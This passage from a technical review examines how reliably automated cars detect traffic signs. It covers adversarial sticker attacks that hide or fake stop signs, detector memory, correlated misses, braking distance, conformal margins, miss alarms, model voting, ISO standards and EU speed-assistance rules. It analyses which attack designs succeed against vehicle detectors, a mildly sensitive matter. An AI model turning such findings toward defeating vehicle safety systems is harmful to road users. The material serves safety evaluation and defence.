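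If both attacks have the same success rate per chance, an appearing attack succeeds overall at least as often as a hiding attack, because it has to work only once, while a hiding attack has to work every time. By the paper's formulas, the gap for five chances is largest, at 93.8 percentage points, when the rate per chance is 50%, and it approaches zero as that rate approaches 0 or 100%. The paper calls the gap "huge" and mistakenly gives 93.8 points as its minimum.

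The researchers then rescored the three hiding attacks on the detectors their designers had targeted, using printed stop signs at up to 30 metres:

| Attack | Detector | Average per frame | Weakest distance band | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLOv5 | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

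A hiding attack fails if it is weak in even one band. On six other detectors, the three attacks had an average success rate of 39.1% per frame but 12.6% by SysHA, and the SysHA figure is much closer to the results on the production cars.

For appearing attacks, the correction goes the other way. On those six detectors, Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack scored 12.4% and their appearing attack scored 64.2%, although the hiding attack had looked stronger per frame. This is consistent with a test in which Ma and colleagues drove two production cars past patterns designed to be detected as a 5 km/h limit or, on one of the cars, a children-crossing sign. They drove each scenario ten times, moving the car away between runs so that an earlier detection couldn't remain in its memory. The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of drives.

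SysHA depends heavily on *t*, the time needed to store a sign, which nobody has measured. The memory test showed only that one second is enough. Halving *t* doubles the number of chances and so squares the score. For Zhao and colleagues' attack at 30 mph (48 km/h), the formula gives about 0.70 if *t* is one second and 0.25 if it is a quarter of a second. The published scores are averages over many assumed values of *t* and three speeds, so they are better for comparing attacks than for predicting what one car will do.

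The formula also shows a weakness in the car tests. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph (8 km/h), the limit on the rooftop car park they used. An approach from 50 metres lasts 22 seconds at that speed, but only about three at 35 mph (56 km/h). If a car needs one second to store a sign, it gets 22 chances in the test and three on the road. A hiding attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance would then work in 10% of the slow drives and 73% of the fast ones. The same stickers could therefore succeed much more often in traffic than the 6.7% measured in the tests.

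### What memory does to ordinary errors

The same arithmetic applies to unaltered signs. If a detector has a 90% chance of missing a sign on each attempt, and the misses are independent, a car that remembers earlier readings still detects the sign in 65% of approaches with ten attempts. But the car also remembers false readings, so a manufacturer that adds memory should also require stronger evidence before the car stores a reading.

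*Beyond Benchmarks* describes a system that keeps the last five classifications of each tracked sign. It locks a label only when that label appears often enough among the five and the classifier's average confidence in it is high enough. Only strong contrary evidence can then change the label. This stops the label from flickering between frames, but it can't help if the classifier is confidently wrong in most of the five frames, and the lock then makes the error harder to correct.

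The effect of a misread speed limit depends partly on whether a later reading replaces it. A car that keeps the first reading relies on the view in which the sign was smallest, while one that keeps the last relies on the closest view, which is normally better but leaves less time to react. Wang and colleagues raise this issue for attacks that change one sign into another, but leave it to future work.

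A system that combines frames must also identify which detections belong to the same sign. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* points out that standard trackers model objects as moving through the image at a steady speed. This suits cars and pedestrians better than signs, which grow and move towards the edge of the image at an increasing rate as the car approaches. The paper's system uses two motion models that account for this, and it missed only 0.49% of hand-labelled signs. It also uses a laser scanner, so the figure doesn't show how well cameras alone would perform.

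Detectors perform worse on video than on still images. *Beyond Benchmarks* tested three existing sign recognition models on the videos that a benchmark's images were taken from, and their mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.50 fell by 20 to 30 points. Published scores therefore leave out some of the misses that memory has to make up for.

### Why misses come in runs

The weakest point of all these calculations is the assumption that each chance to detect a sign is independent of the last. A faded or unfamiliar sign, for example, stays that way for the whole approach.

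Suppose 90% of signs are easy, and a detector has a 5% chance of missing one at each look, while the other 10% are hard, and it has a 95% chance of missing one. Its average miss rate is 14%, and it would miss about 6% of signs in all ten of a car's looks, nearly all of them hard ones. A second detector with an independent 14% chance of a miss at every look, whatever the sign, would miss all ten about three times in a billion. The two detectors would have the same result in a test that reports only the average miss rate.

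Real detectors behave more like the mixture. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, counted how many frames passed before a detector first found each object in a set of general videos. If its misses were independent, a Faster R-CNN with the same average delay would have taken more than 100 frames to find 0.4% of objects, but it took that long for 3.6%. For another detector, R-FCN, the figures were 5.3% expected and 10.2% observed. The objects with the longest delays were mostly blurred, low in resolution or partly hidden. Small objects took 11 to 16 frames to find on average, compared with about six for large ones.

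Average precision does not measure any of this. Mao and colleagues point out that a detector gets the same score for finding an object in every other frame as for finding it only in the second half of its appearance. For a car approaching a stop sign, detection in every other frame is nearly as good as detection in every frame, but detection only in the second half may come too late to be useful.

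Correlation also changes the results for attacks. In the earlier example, the hiding attack's probability of success was 35% if the ten chances were independent, but it would be 90% if they all succeeded or failed together. The false sign's probability would fall from 40% to 5%. Real cases lie in between, so formulas that assume independence tend to underestimate hiding attacks and overestimate appearing attacks.

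Whether an error persists across frames depends on its cause. For a car detecting oncoming traffic, Salay and colleagues treat errors caused by rain as independent, because rain disturbs each measurement separately. But an oncoming car whose reflective surface makes it hard to detect will stay hard to detect in every frame. Engineers would therefore have to multiply error probabilities separately for each cause, and only where independence is plausible.

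Software that assumes independence can also discard good detections. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a car that a laser-based detector missed for three frames, probably because it was black and far away. A tracker that assumes each miss has an independent 5% chance would lower the estimated probability that the car exists from 99.9% to 11%. A tracker that accounts for persistent misses would lower it only to 87.5%. A sign tracker could make the same mistake when a lamp post hides a sign.

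The length of a gap in detection can matter more than the number of misses. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle. Detecting the lead vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%, while the length of the gaps had a much stronger effect. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a similar case with a stopped car ahead. The tracker drops the car after nine misses in a row and five more lead to a crash, whereas fourteen scattered misses would do no harm.

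### Detecting the sign in time to brake

The vehicle can remember a sign only after first detecting it, and for a stop sign that can leave too little distance to stop. Late detection matters less for speed limit signs, because a new limit applies only once the car passes the sign, and the sign appears largest in the image just before that.

A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. Wang, Luo and colleagues used this distance in their 2023 study of altered stop signs. They filmed printed signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres, measured how often four detectors detected the signs in each of nine distance bands, and fed detections at those rates to a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes.

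The first tests covered five pairings of a published attack with a detector, at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The car never ran the stop sign, although the strongest attack had hidden it in 71% of frames on average. That figure overstates the attack's effect, because the detector, YOLOv2, also missed every unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. The attacks failed mainly because, just before the last point at which the car could brake in time, the detectors still found the sign often enough for the tracker to keep it. At 30 mph that point is about 15 metres from the sign, and YOLOv3 still found one altered sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

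The researchers then redesigned the attacks for the stretch of road that matters, from the farthest distance at which the detector finds the sign to the last point at which the car can stop. They also gave small sign sizes more weight, because a distant sign stays small for many frames. Across the pairings they compared, the share of runs in which the car ran the sign rose by about 70 percentage points. These are the results for the redesigned attack on YOLOv5, alongside stopping distances calculated for hard and gentle braking:

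| Speed | Stopping distance at 6.0 m/s² | Stopping distance at 3.4 m/s² | Runs in which the car ran the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 10 m | 18 m | 10% |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 15 m | 26 m | 80% |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 20 m | 36 m | 100% |

The 10% at the lowest speed also required an extra adjustment to the pattern. At higher speeds the car has to detect the sign from farther away, where it appears smaller and is easier to hide.

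The reassuring first result depends on hard braking. With hard braking, the original attack on YOLOv5 never made the car run the sign under either tracker's settings. When the researchers simulated gentler braking at 35 mph, the car ran the sign in 20% of simulations with one tracker's settings and 50% with the other's.

The same failure can occur with an unaltered sign. A detector that first finds stop signs at 20 metres, as YOLOv2 did, leaves almost no margin at 35 mph even with hard braking. The paper's tables are inconsistent about violations with unaltered signs. The first lists none at any speed, but the later comparison includes only cases without such violations and omits YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph, which suggests that violations occurred at those speeds.

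The simulation also drew each miss independently at random. A tracker drops a sign only after a run of misses, six in one of the settings tested. If an attack hides the sign in 60% of frames, independent draws give a less than 5% chance of six straight misses starting at a given frame. On a real road the misses would cluster, so the original attacks may be more dangerous than the simulation's zeros suggest.

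*AdROD* (2026), a newer simulation study, ran the detector on rendered images as the car drove. The car began to stop once the detector had found the sign in three frames within a short window, two of them consecutive. It stopped safely for unaltered signs at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With an altered sign and an undefended YOLO detector, it missed more stops as its speed rose. At 40 km/h it missed over half of them, even with the pattern's brightness partly matched to its surroundings, which weakens the attack.

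Running the undefended detector more often per second made little difference. Extra runs should have helped if misses were independent, so this is another hint that misses persist from frame to frame.

The same study's outdoor test shows how memory could defeat such an attack. As a real car approached from 20 metres, the printed pattern had no effect until 12 metres, then hid the sign in 78% of frames, and in all of them between 8 and 4 metres. A car with memory would probably have stored the sign before the attack began to work.

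*Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested a simulated car at a much higher speed, 85 km/h. The car braked for an ordinary stop sign but drove past an altered one. The paper reports only one final position for each sign, so it demonstrates the failure but does not establish how often it happens.

Timing limits appearing attacks as well. Ma and colleagues put false stop signs in front of a simulated car, with ten runs for each design. Their own pattern, which the detector recognised from far away, made the car stop every time. Three earlier designs never made it stop, which the researchers attribute to those designs' short range. In a separate outdoor comparison, one of the earlier designs worked only within about 15 metres, while the new pattern worked from 30. A single detection may be enough to display a false sign on the dashboard, but a car that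 detects the sign only at the last moment may drive past without braking.

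## Bounding and compensating for detector error

Memory helps a car only with signs that the detector reports at least once. Other techniques correct or check the detector's output within a single frame, without retraining it. Engineers can enlarge every bounding box, set margins from past errors, train a second model to detect missed signs, or combine several models' outputs by voting. Researchers developed some of these techniques for obstacle avoidance, and not all of them work well for signs.

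### Enlarging the box

Schuster and colleagues ask how much a predicted box must grow to contain the whole object if its IoU with the true box never falls below a known limit *a*. They keep the box's centre fixed and multiply its width and height by the same factor:

factor = 2/a − 1

This gives 3 for an IoU limit of 0.5 and about 1.86 for 0.7. The proof looks at the overlap between the two boxes:

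1. The union of the boxes is at least as large as the true box. If the IoU is at least *a*, the overlap therefore covers at least a share *a* of the true box.
2. The overlap is a rectangle inside the true box, so its share of the area is its share of the width times its share of the height. Neither share can exceed 1, so each must be at least *a*.
3. If the true box has width *W*, the overlap is at least *aW* wide. At worst, the missing (1 − a)W lies entirely on one side.
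4. The overlap extends aW/2 from its centre and would have to extend aW/2 + (1 − a)W to cover the missing strip. Dividing the second length by the first gives 2/a − 1. The same reasoning applies to the height.
5. The predicted box contains the overlap, and still contains it if both grow by the same factor about their own centres. The enlarged predicted box therefore contains the true box.

Enlarging a detected box about its centre to less than three times its width does not always cover the whole sign. For example, a box that covers only the left half of a 24-pixel-wide sign is 12 pixels wide and has an IoU of 0.50. Its centre is 18 pixels from the sign's right edge, so the box must be 36 pixels wide to reach that edge.

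Most errors require a much smaller factor. In the earlier example, a 24-pixel box lies four pixels off on both axes, which gives an IoU of 0.53 and a factor of 2.76 from the formula. Because that box already has the right size, a factor of 1.33 is enough.

Schuster and colleagues compared their proven factors with measured ones. They took a YOLOv5 detector pretrained on COCO, trained it further on images from a driving simulator, and measured how much its boxes had to widen to contain each car in the training images:

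| Lowest IoU allowed | Proven factor | Largest measured factor | Average measured factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

An engineer could choose a factor between the average and the worst case. At an IoU limit of 0.5, six standard deviations above the average is 1.78. Schuster and colleagues point out that fewer than 2.8% of boxes can need a larger factor, whatever the distribution. However, the largest measured factor was ten standard deviations above the average, so 1.78 would have failed for at least one car. The simulated images also include labelled traffic signs, but the researchers report factors only for cars.

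A measured factor holds on the road only if the training images represent the road well, and Cheng and colleagues had to assume a very strong form of this to complete their formal proof. A proven factor doesn't need that assumption but needs a lower limit on IoU, which only data can support. For small signs, the limit would have to be low, because an error of a pixel or two sharply lowers their IoU.

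Enlarging a detected box to contain the whole object helps a car avoid obstacles, but for a sign it only keeps the whole symbol inside the crop that goes to the classifier. If the original box was accurate, tripling its width and height leaves it filling only a ninth of the crop, which may also contain the next sign on the post. The sign would then be only about 11 pixels wide in a classifier's 32-pixel input. Software that estimates distance from the height of the box should keep the original box, because tripling the height cuts the estimate to a third.

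A modest border is more sensible for signs. Edge-TSR adds 20% on each side, which makes the box 1.4 times as wide and tall. By the formula, this guarantees containment only if the IoU is at least 0.83. But if the original box is the right size and only displaced, the enlarged box still contains the sign when the shift is up to a fifth of the sign's width on both axes, which corresponds to an IoU as low as 0.47.

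### Setting margins from past errors

Conformal prediction replaces the worst case with an error rate that the engineer chooses. Suppose the boxes should contain the whole sign 90% of the time. The engineer takes 19 detected signs that the detector did not train on, and measures how many pixels each box falls short on its worst side. Sorted by size, the shortfalls might be:

0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 9

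With *n* signs and an allowed error rate α, the margin is the *k*th value, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Here *n* = 19 and α = 0.1, so *k* = 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th value is 5. The software therefore adds five pixels to every side of every later box.

If the next sign comes from the same conditions as the first 19, its shortfall is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The margin fails only if the new shortfall is one of the two largest, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. This holds regardless of how the detector works or how its errors are distributed.

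A fixed margin affects small signs most. Adding five pixels per side turns a 12-pixel box into a 22-pixel one but widens a 96-pixel box by only about a tenth. The alternative is to measure shortfalls as a share of the box's width and height.

The closest tests to road-sign detection use railway signals. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) used detectors pretrained on COCO and kept only their "traffic light" class. The boxes from the best detector, DiffusionDet, fully enclosed only 10.6% of the signals it detected.

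The researchers then set margins on 700 images with a target of 90%. On separate test images, fixed margins raised the share to 92.1% and proportional margins to 89.4%. The proportional margins made the average box 2.26 times as large. The method therefore worked as intended, but these percentages cover only detected signals. Andéol and colleagues state that margins on individual boxes can't compensate for missed signals.

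In their next paper, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that YOLOv5 needed the smallest margins of three pretrained detectors, although its AP was only 0.23, compared with 0.45 for DiffusionDet. YOLOv5 reported few signals but placed those boxes well, so comparing margins alone would favour the detector that misses more signals.

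The researchers also tried a stricter rule that counts a missed signal as uncovered. Under this rule, no margin could cover an average of 90% of the signals in an image for either the pretrained YOLOv5 or DETR, because too many images had no box to enlarge.

After fine-tuning on railway images, YOLOv5 met the target only when its boxes were enlarged about 13 times in each direction. A box that large can extend over another signal that the detector missed. The missed signal then counts as covered under the rule, but this kind of coverage doesn't help a car read a sign.

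A later method, from *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025), addresses missing boxes more directly. It first lowers the confidence threshold until the detector almost always keeps at least as many boxes as there are objects. It then sets the margins and gives each box a set of possible labels instead of one.

On COCO photographs, with an error target of 10% for boxes and labels together, DETR kept 26 boxes per image on average under the strictest rule and 19 under a looser one. The method doesn't penalise false alarms, which matter for a car that stores every sign it detects. Its rules for the number of boxes also ignore position, so a false alarm elsewhere in the image can count in place of a missing box.

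The sets of labels could be useful for signs. A car that receives "60 or 80" could obey the lower limit. However, the size of the sets depended heavily on how the researchers matched objects to boxes:

| Matching | Error target | Box enlargement per side length | Labels per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| By position | 10% | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| By label | 10% | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| By both | 10% | 1.40 | 8.7 |
| By both | 20% | 1.04 | 0.9 |

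COCO has 80 classes, so 44 possible labels give very little information about an object. An average below one label per box means that some boxes received none. At the 10% target, even the compromise left almost nine candidate labels per box, too many to identify a speed limit.

All these guarantees assume that the new images and the calibration images are drawn independently from the same distribution. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so the railway researchers kept at least three seconds between frames in the first study and five in the second. The assumption also fails in fog, in an unfamiliar country, or when an attacker alters signs.

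The guarantee also holds only on average. If a car sees four near signs for every distant one, margins that contain 99% of the near signs and 54% of the distant ones meet a 90% target. Engineers could calibrate the margins separately for each size of sign, but they would need enough examples of each.

### Raising an alarm for a missed sign

*TRIM* (2026) describes laser-based detectors' misses as silent, because the planning software gets no indication that an object was missed. A miss alarm is a second model that checks for signs of a miss while the car is driving.

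*Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019) describes a system that flags traffic signs a detector has missed. The detector was an SSD model pretrained on COCO and fine-tuned on Belgian signs. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, it missed 25% of the Belgian test signs in the original images, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. Reducing the rain and fog figures to 25% would have required accepting every box the network proposed. A threshold calibrated in clear weather can evidently fail badly when the weather changes.

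The alarm relies on the observation that a missed sign often still produces strong activity in the detector's feature grids. It works in four steps:

1. Software reduces one feature grid to a single layer by keeping the strongest value at each position.
2. It outlines the areas of strong activity and ignores those where the detector has already reported a sign.
3. For each remaining area, it records the strongest value in each of 4,640 feature channels.
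4. A small classifier uses these values to decide whether the area contains a missed sign or something else.

The researchers set the alarm to catch 80% of missed signs and measured its precision, the share of alarms that pointed to a real miss:

| Test images | Original | Simulated rain | Simulated fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 90.0% | 89.1% | 76.5% |
| Germany | 90.8% | 83.0% | 79.3% |

For every 100 missed signs in the original Belgian images, the alarm would catch 80 and raise about nine false alarms. In fog, it would raise about 25 false alarms. Neither model was trained on German images, though German and Belgian signs look much alike. A comparison model that examined the image content of rejected boxes reached only 49% precision on the original Belgian images, so the detector's internal features evidently contain useful information that its final output omits.

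If the alarm caught 80% of all misses, the share of signs missed without a warning would fall from 25% to 5% in clear weather and from 60% to 12% in fog. The true figures are probably higher because the classifier can examine only signs that produced an area of strong activity. Rahman and colleagues don't report how many missed signs produced none. They also didn't test whether a hiding attack might suppress this activity.

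The alarm gives the position of a possible sign but not its type, so the car still has to process that part of the image again, perhaps after enlarging it. Rahman and colleagues also suggest asking a human to take over if alarms become frequent.

Newer alarms often assess the whole frame instead. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) averages each layer's features over the image, combines four layers, and predicts whether the detector has missed at least one vehicle or person. On BDD100K, it flagged 97% of the frames in which Faster R-CNN had missed an object, but its F1 score of 0.81 implies that about three in ten alarms were false. It was also only modestly good at ranking frames with missed objects above those without, scoring 0.72, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

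This kind of alarm would probably work less well for signs. A typical sign is so small that it contributes very little to an average over the whole frame. Also, on a busy street, a warning that the detector has missed something doesn't indicate whether it has missed a stop sign.

Other monitors address parts of this problem. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* treats a missed car as hazardous only if it is inside a region of interest. For signs, that region could be the roadside ahead, up to the last point at which the car can brake. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) predicts missed people by comparing a detector's features with those of a large general-purpose vision model. It aims to catch failures in which the detector's own features look normal, where the sign alarm is weakest. *TRIM* follows the detector's activity over several frames, which could suit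 signs because misses often persist from one frame to the next.

### Letting several models vote

N-version programming is an old software engineering technique in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the majority answer is used. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the full benefit requires the versions to fail independently, and describes an experiment in which they failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. It also cites later work suggesting that using several versions can still improve reliability in practice.

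In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) applied the idea to cropped images of German signs. They trained AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 classifiers on the same images. Each classifier gives a probability for every sign type. The system multiplies each probability by its classifier's weight, adds the results for each type, and chooses the type with the highest total.

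The weights depend on how dangerous each model's mistakes are. Confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing is fairly harmless, while reading a 20 km/h limit as 70 could cause a serious accident. The researchers gave harmless errors 0 points, minor ones 1 and severe ones 10, then averaged the points over half of the test images. The lower a model's average, the more weight it received. EfficientNetB0 got 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126. These are the results on the other half, which contained 6,315 images:

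| System | Correct | Severe errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 | 155 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 | 62 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Unweighted probabilities | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Weighted probabilities | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

The weighted system classified about 17 more images correctly than the best single model and made six fewer severe errors. When the researchers split the test images again at random, the system made only two fewer severe errors than EfficientNetB0, so the benefit is small and uncertain. A plain majority vote did worse than EfficientNetB0 alone.

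These results also show that the models do not err independently. Their error rates are 5.83%, 2.63% and 1.87%, so if their errors were independent, two or more models would be wrong on about 0.31% of images, or 19 of them. A majority vote can fail only if at least two of the three models are wrong, and it failed on 2.12% of images, or about 134. The models therefore erred together at least seven times as often as independence would predict. This is unsurprising, since they learned from the same photographs and all have difficulty with blurred or faded signs.

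Gao and colleagues also tested images with small pixel changes designed to cause errors. With the stronger of two attacks at its milder setting, the single models classified 47% to 57% of signs correctly and the weighted system 62%. The weighted system made 48 severe errors, compared with 118 for the best single model. The comparison is hard to interpret because the researchers don't specify which model the altered images targeted. If the images targeted only one model, they were easier for the other two to classify. The attacks also changed pixels directly in cropped images, so the results don't show how well voting would work with stickers on real signs.

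The classifiers received cropped signs, so their vote can't recover a sign that the detector missed. Voting among several detectors can recover it if at least one of them finds it. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) defines two measures, coverage, which is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and certainty, which is the share that all of them get right. If two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle and neither finds a dog, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. Coverage is the upper bound on the reliability of any voting rule, because no vote can recover an object that every detector missed, and certainty is the lower bound.

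The possible gain from combining detectors depends on how much their misses overlap. If two detectors each miss 20% of signs, together they find 96% when their misses are independent but only 80% when they miss the same signs. Accepting a sign that any one detector reports gives the fewest misses but the most false alarms, while requiring all detectors to agree gives the fewest false alarms but the most misses.

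Detectors' errors probably overlap heavily on distant signs, because every detector receives the same few pixels. This may be why merging three detectors in the AI City Challenge barely helped with small objects. Nagao and Machida also build versions from different cameras. A second camera with a narrower field of view would probably help more with distant signs than a second network, because it would capture each sign with more pixels.

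### Which errors each technique covers

| Technique | Misplaced box | Missed sign | Misread sign | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven enlargement | Yes | No | No | IoU never falls below the limit |
| Conformal margins on detected signs | Yes, at a chosen rate | No | No | New signs resemble the calibration signs |
| Conformal threshold, margins and label sets | Yes, on average | Partly, with more false alarms | Yes, if the sets stay small | New images resemble the calibration images |
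| Miss alarm | No | Partly, gives position but not type | No | The missed sign leaves a trace in the features |
| Voting among classifiers | No | No | Partly | The models misread different signs |
| Voting among detectors | Partly | Partly | Partly | The detectors fail on different signs |

Bounding the error in a box and adding margins cannot recover signs that the detector misses. Suppose a detector finds 75% of signs in a frame, as the Belgian detector did in clear weather. If margins keep the whole sign in the crop for 90% of these, and a vote reads 98.4% of the complete crops correctly, the system correctly reads about 66% of all signs from complete crops. Perfect boxes would raise this to 74%, and perfect reading would raise it to 67.5%. Halving the number of missed signs would raise it the most, to 77%.

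## What standards, regulators and road incidents add

A manufacturer needs a safety case that connects the share of signs its system reads correctly to what the car will do on the road, because that share alone doesn't show whether the car is safe to sell. International standards describe how to build a safety case, and European law also sets a numerical target for speed limit signs.

### What the standards ask for

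A car can miss a sign even when every part works as designed, for example because the sun is low or the sign's paint has faded. The older safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken camera. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, from the limits of the function or from foreseeable misuse.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. For example, a stop sign half hidden by a branch is a known hazardous scenario once someone has thought of it. Engineers must show that the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptably low. They must also search for unknown ones through road driving and simulation until they can argue that the remaining risk is small. They must keep monitoring the cars in use. The standard sets no minimum detection rate. Cheng and colleagues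 describe it as a high-level method that leaves engineers to work out how to construct the evidence.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) Under this guidance, engineers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, specify and check the training and test data, and set out an argument that the component meets its requirements. For a sign detector, specifying the data includes stating which sign types, distances and weather conditions it must cover. The document doesn't set a required mean average precision (mAP).

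### One claim, from hazard to evidence

If the claim is that a car recognises a stop sign early enough to stop, the hazard is that the car enters the junction without stopping and hits crossing traffic.

At 50 km/h, a car that brakes gently, at 3.4 m/s², needs 28 metres to stop. If the software takes half a second to confirm the sign and start braking, the car covers another 7 metres, so recognising the sign "early enough" means recognising it at least 35 metres away. With the 60-degree example camera, a 75-centimetre sign at that distance is 24 pixels wide, or 12 after the software reduces the image to a width of 640 pixels. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 2 m/s², the distance grows to 55 metres, at which the sign is 15 pixels wide, or 7.5 in the reduced image. Bad weather therefore makes it harder to recognise the sign in time, even if rain or fog doesn't blur the image.

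Engineers must then decide how often the car may fail. If they accept one late recognition in 10,000 approaches, they would need about 30,000 approaches to different signs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the car meets that limit. This follows from the rule of thumb that *n* independent trials without a failure show, at that confidence level, a failure rate below 3/*n*. Research test sets are far smaller. Even if Lee and Kim's detector had found all 47 octagonal signs in its test, that would have shown only that its miss rate was below about 6%.

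An mAP score supports little of this argument:

| Step in the argument | What mAP contributes | What else the case needs |
|---|---|---|
| The detector recognises stop signs | Some support, if the AP for stop signs is given separately | The miss rate at the confidence threshold the car uses |
| It does so at 35 metres | Nothing, unless scored by distance or pixel size | Results for signs about 24 pixels wide |
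| It does so at night and in bad weather | Only an average over the conditions in the test images | Separate results for each condition |
| It does so in time on nearly every approach | Nothing | The distance of first reliable recognition, measured on video |
| The tests represent the roads where the car will drive | Nothing | Checks on the data, a search for unknown hazards, and monitoring |
| The car brakes and stays stopped | Nothing | Tests of the whole vehicle |

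An average over classes can hide a failure on the class that matters most. If a detector scores 0.92 on each of 39 sign types and 0.12 on stop signs, its mAP over all 40 is still 0.90. Reporting the stop sign score separately reveals the failure, but that score still combines near and distant signs. Some test sets, such as Tabernik and Skočaj's, leave out signs as small as the 24-pixel one in this example.

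AP also summarises performance over all confidence thresholds, while a car's detector uses only one. Engineers need to test that threshold in each kind of weather, because the Belgian sign detector missed far more signs in simulated fog at the same threshold.

A detector's score on a fixed set of images doesn't measure its performance in conditions those images don't include. mAP is still useful for comparing versions of a detector, and a sudden drop after an update is a good reason to stop a release.

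Some safety cases assign a confidence level to each piece of evidence and combine these into one figure for the whole claim. Cheng and colleagues show that this figure is at best an upper limit. In their pedestrian example, an engineer who is 100% sure of both pieces of evidence could calculate 100% confidence in the conclusion, even though it doesn't follow without the premise about the annotators' boxes. A stop sign argument has the same weakness if it includes proof that the car recognises the sign and can brake in time, but leaves out the requirement that the car stay stopped until it may go.

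### The European rule for speed limits

The European Union has required intelligent speed assistance (ISA) on every new car since July 2024. ISA shows the driver the current speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or tries to hold the car to it. The driver can override the system or switch it off. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets targets for how well the system determines the speed limit, whether from a camera, map data or both, but sets none for the detector itself.

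For signs that show a number, the system must determine the speed limit no later than two seconds after the car passes the sign. At 50 km/h, the car travels 28 metres in that time. That delay is tolerable for displaying a speed limit, but recognising a stop sign that late would be useless.

The requirement applies only in favourable conditions. The sign must meet national standards for design, size and position, and have no significant damage. It must also be completely uncovered and in clear view for at least one second. The regulation includes night driving but excludes blinding sunlight, fog, heavy rain and snow. The test therefore omits many of the conditions that most concern safety engineers.

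One test uses signs with numbers and is meant to ensure that cars recognise temporary signs, such as those at roadworks, which a stored map may not include. Another covers the official catalogue of signs, including those that imply a speed limit without stating it. The third is a drive on public roads, where the system must have the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each road type: urban roads, motorways and similar roads, and other non-urban roads. The manufacturer and the approval authority agree on the route beforehand and may not choose an extreme one.

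The road test is 250 miles (400 km) long, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. A car can therefore pass after showing the wrong limit for 40 km. The European Commission's explanatory memorandum records concerns raised during consultation that this target would be particularly hard to meet for signs without a number.

Because one drive can't represent conditions in every member state, manufacturers must also document how they identified difficult situations across the EU and checked their map data. They must keep the system reliable for at least 14 years after building the car. If the system has no reliable speed limit and displays an assumed one, it must put a question mark beside the number.

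### What independent road tests found

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, spent more than three weeks driving three cars for about 4,500 miles (7,200 km). It measured accuracy by distance, as the European rule does, and also checked whether each car showed the right limit whenever the limit changed. Auto Express gives the results:

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct when the limit changed |
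|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

All three cars exceeded the European threshold of 90% by distance, but the MG was wrong at about one in four speed limit changes. The two measures differ because a car may correct an error before the next change. Suppose the limit changes 100 times on a 100-kilometre route, and a car is wrong at 25 changes but corrects itself after 350 metres each time. It is wrong for 8.75 kilometres, so it scores 91% by distance and 75% by change. Both scores would be 75% if the changes were evenly spaced and each error lasted until the next change.

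Thatcham argues that approval tests should count speed-limit changes, because that is when the driver needs the information. Awan (2026) reports in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that Thatcham is concerned drivers who lose confidence in the system will turn it off. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, suggested to Auto Express a minimum score of 90% on these changes, which only the BMW would have met.

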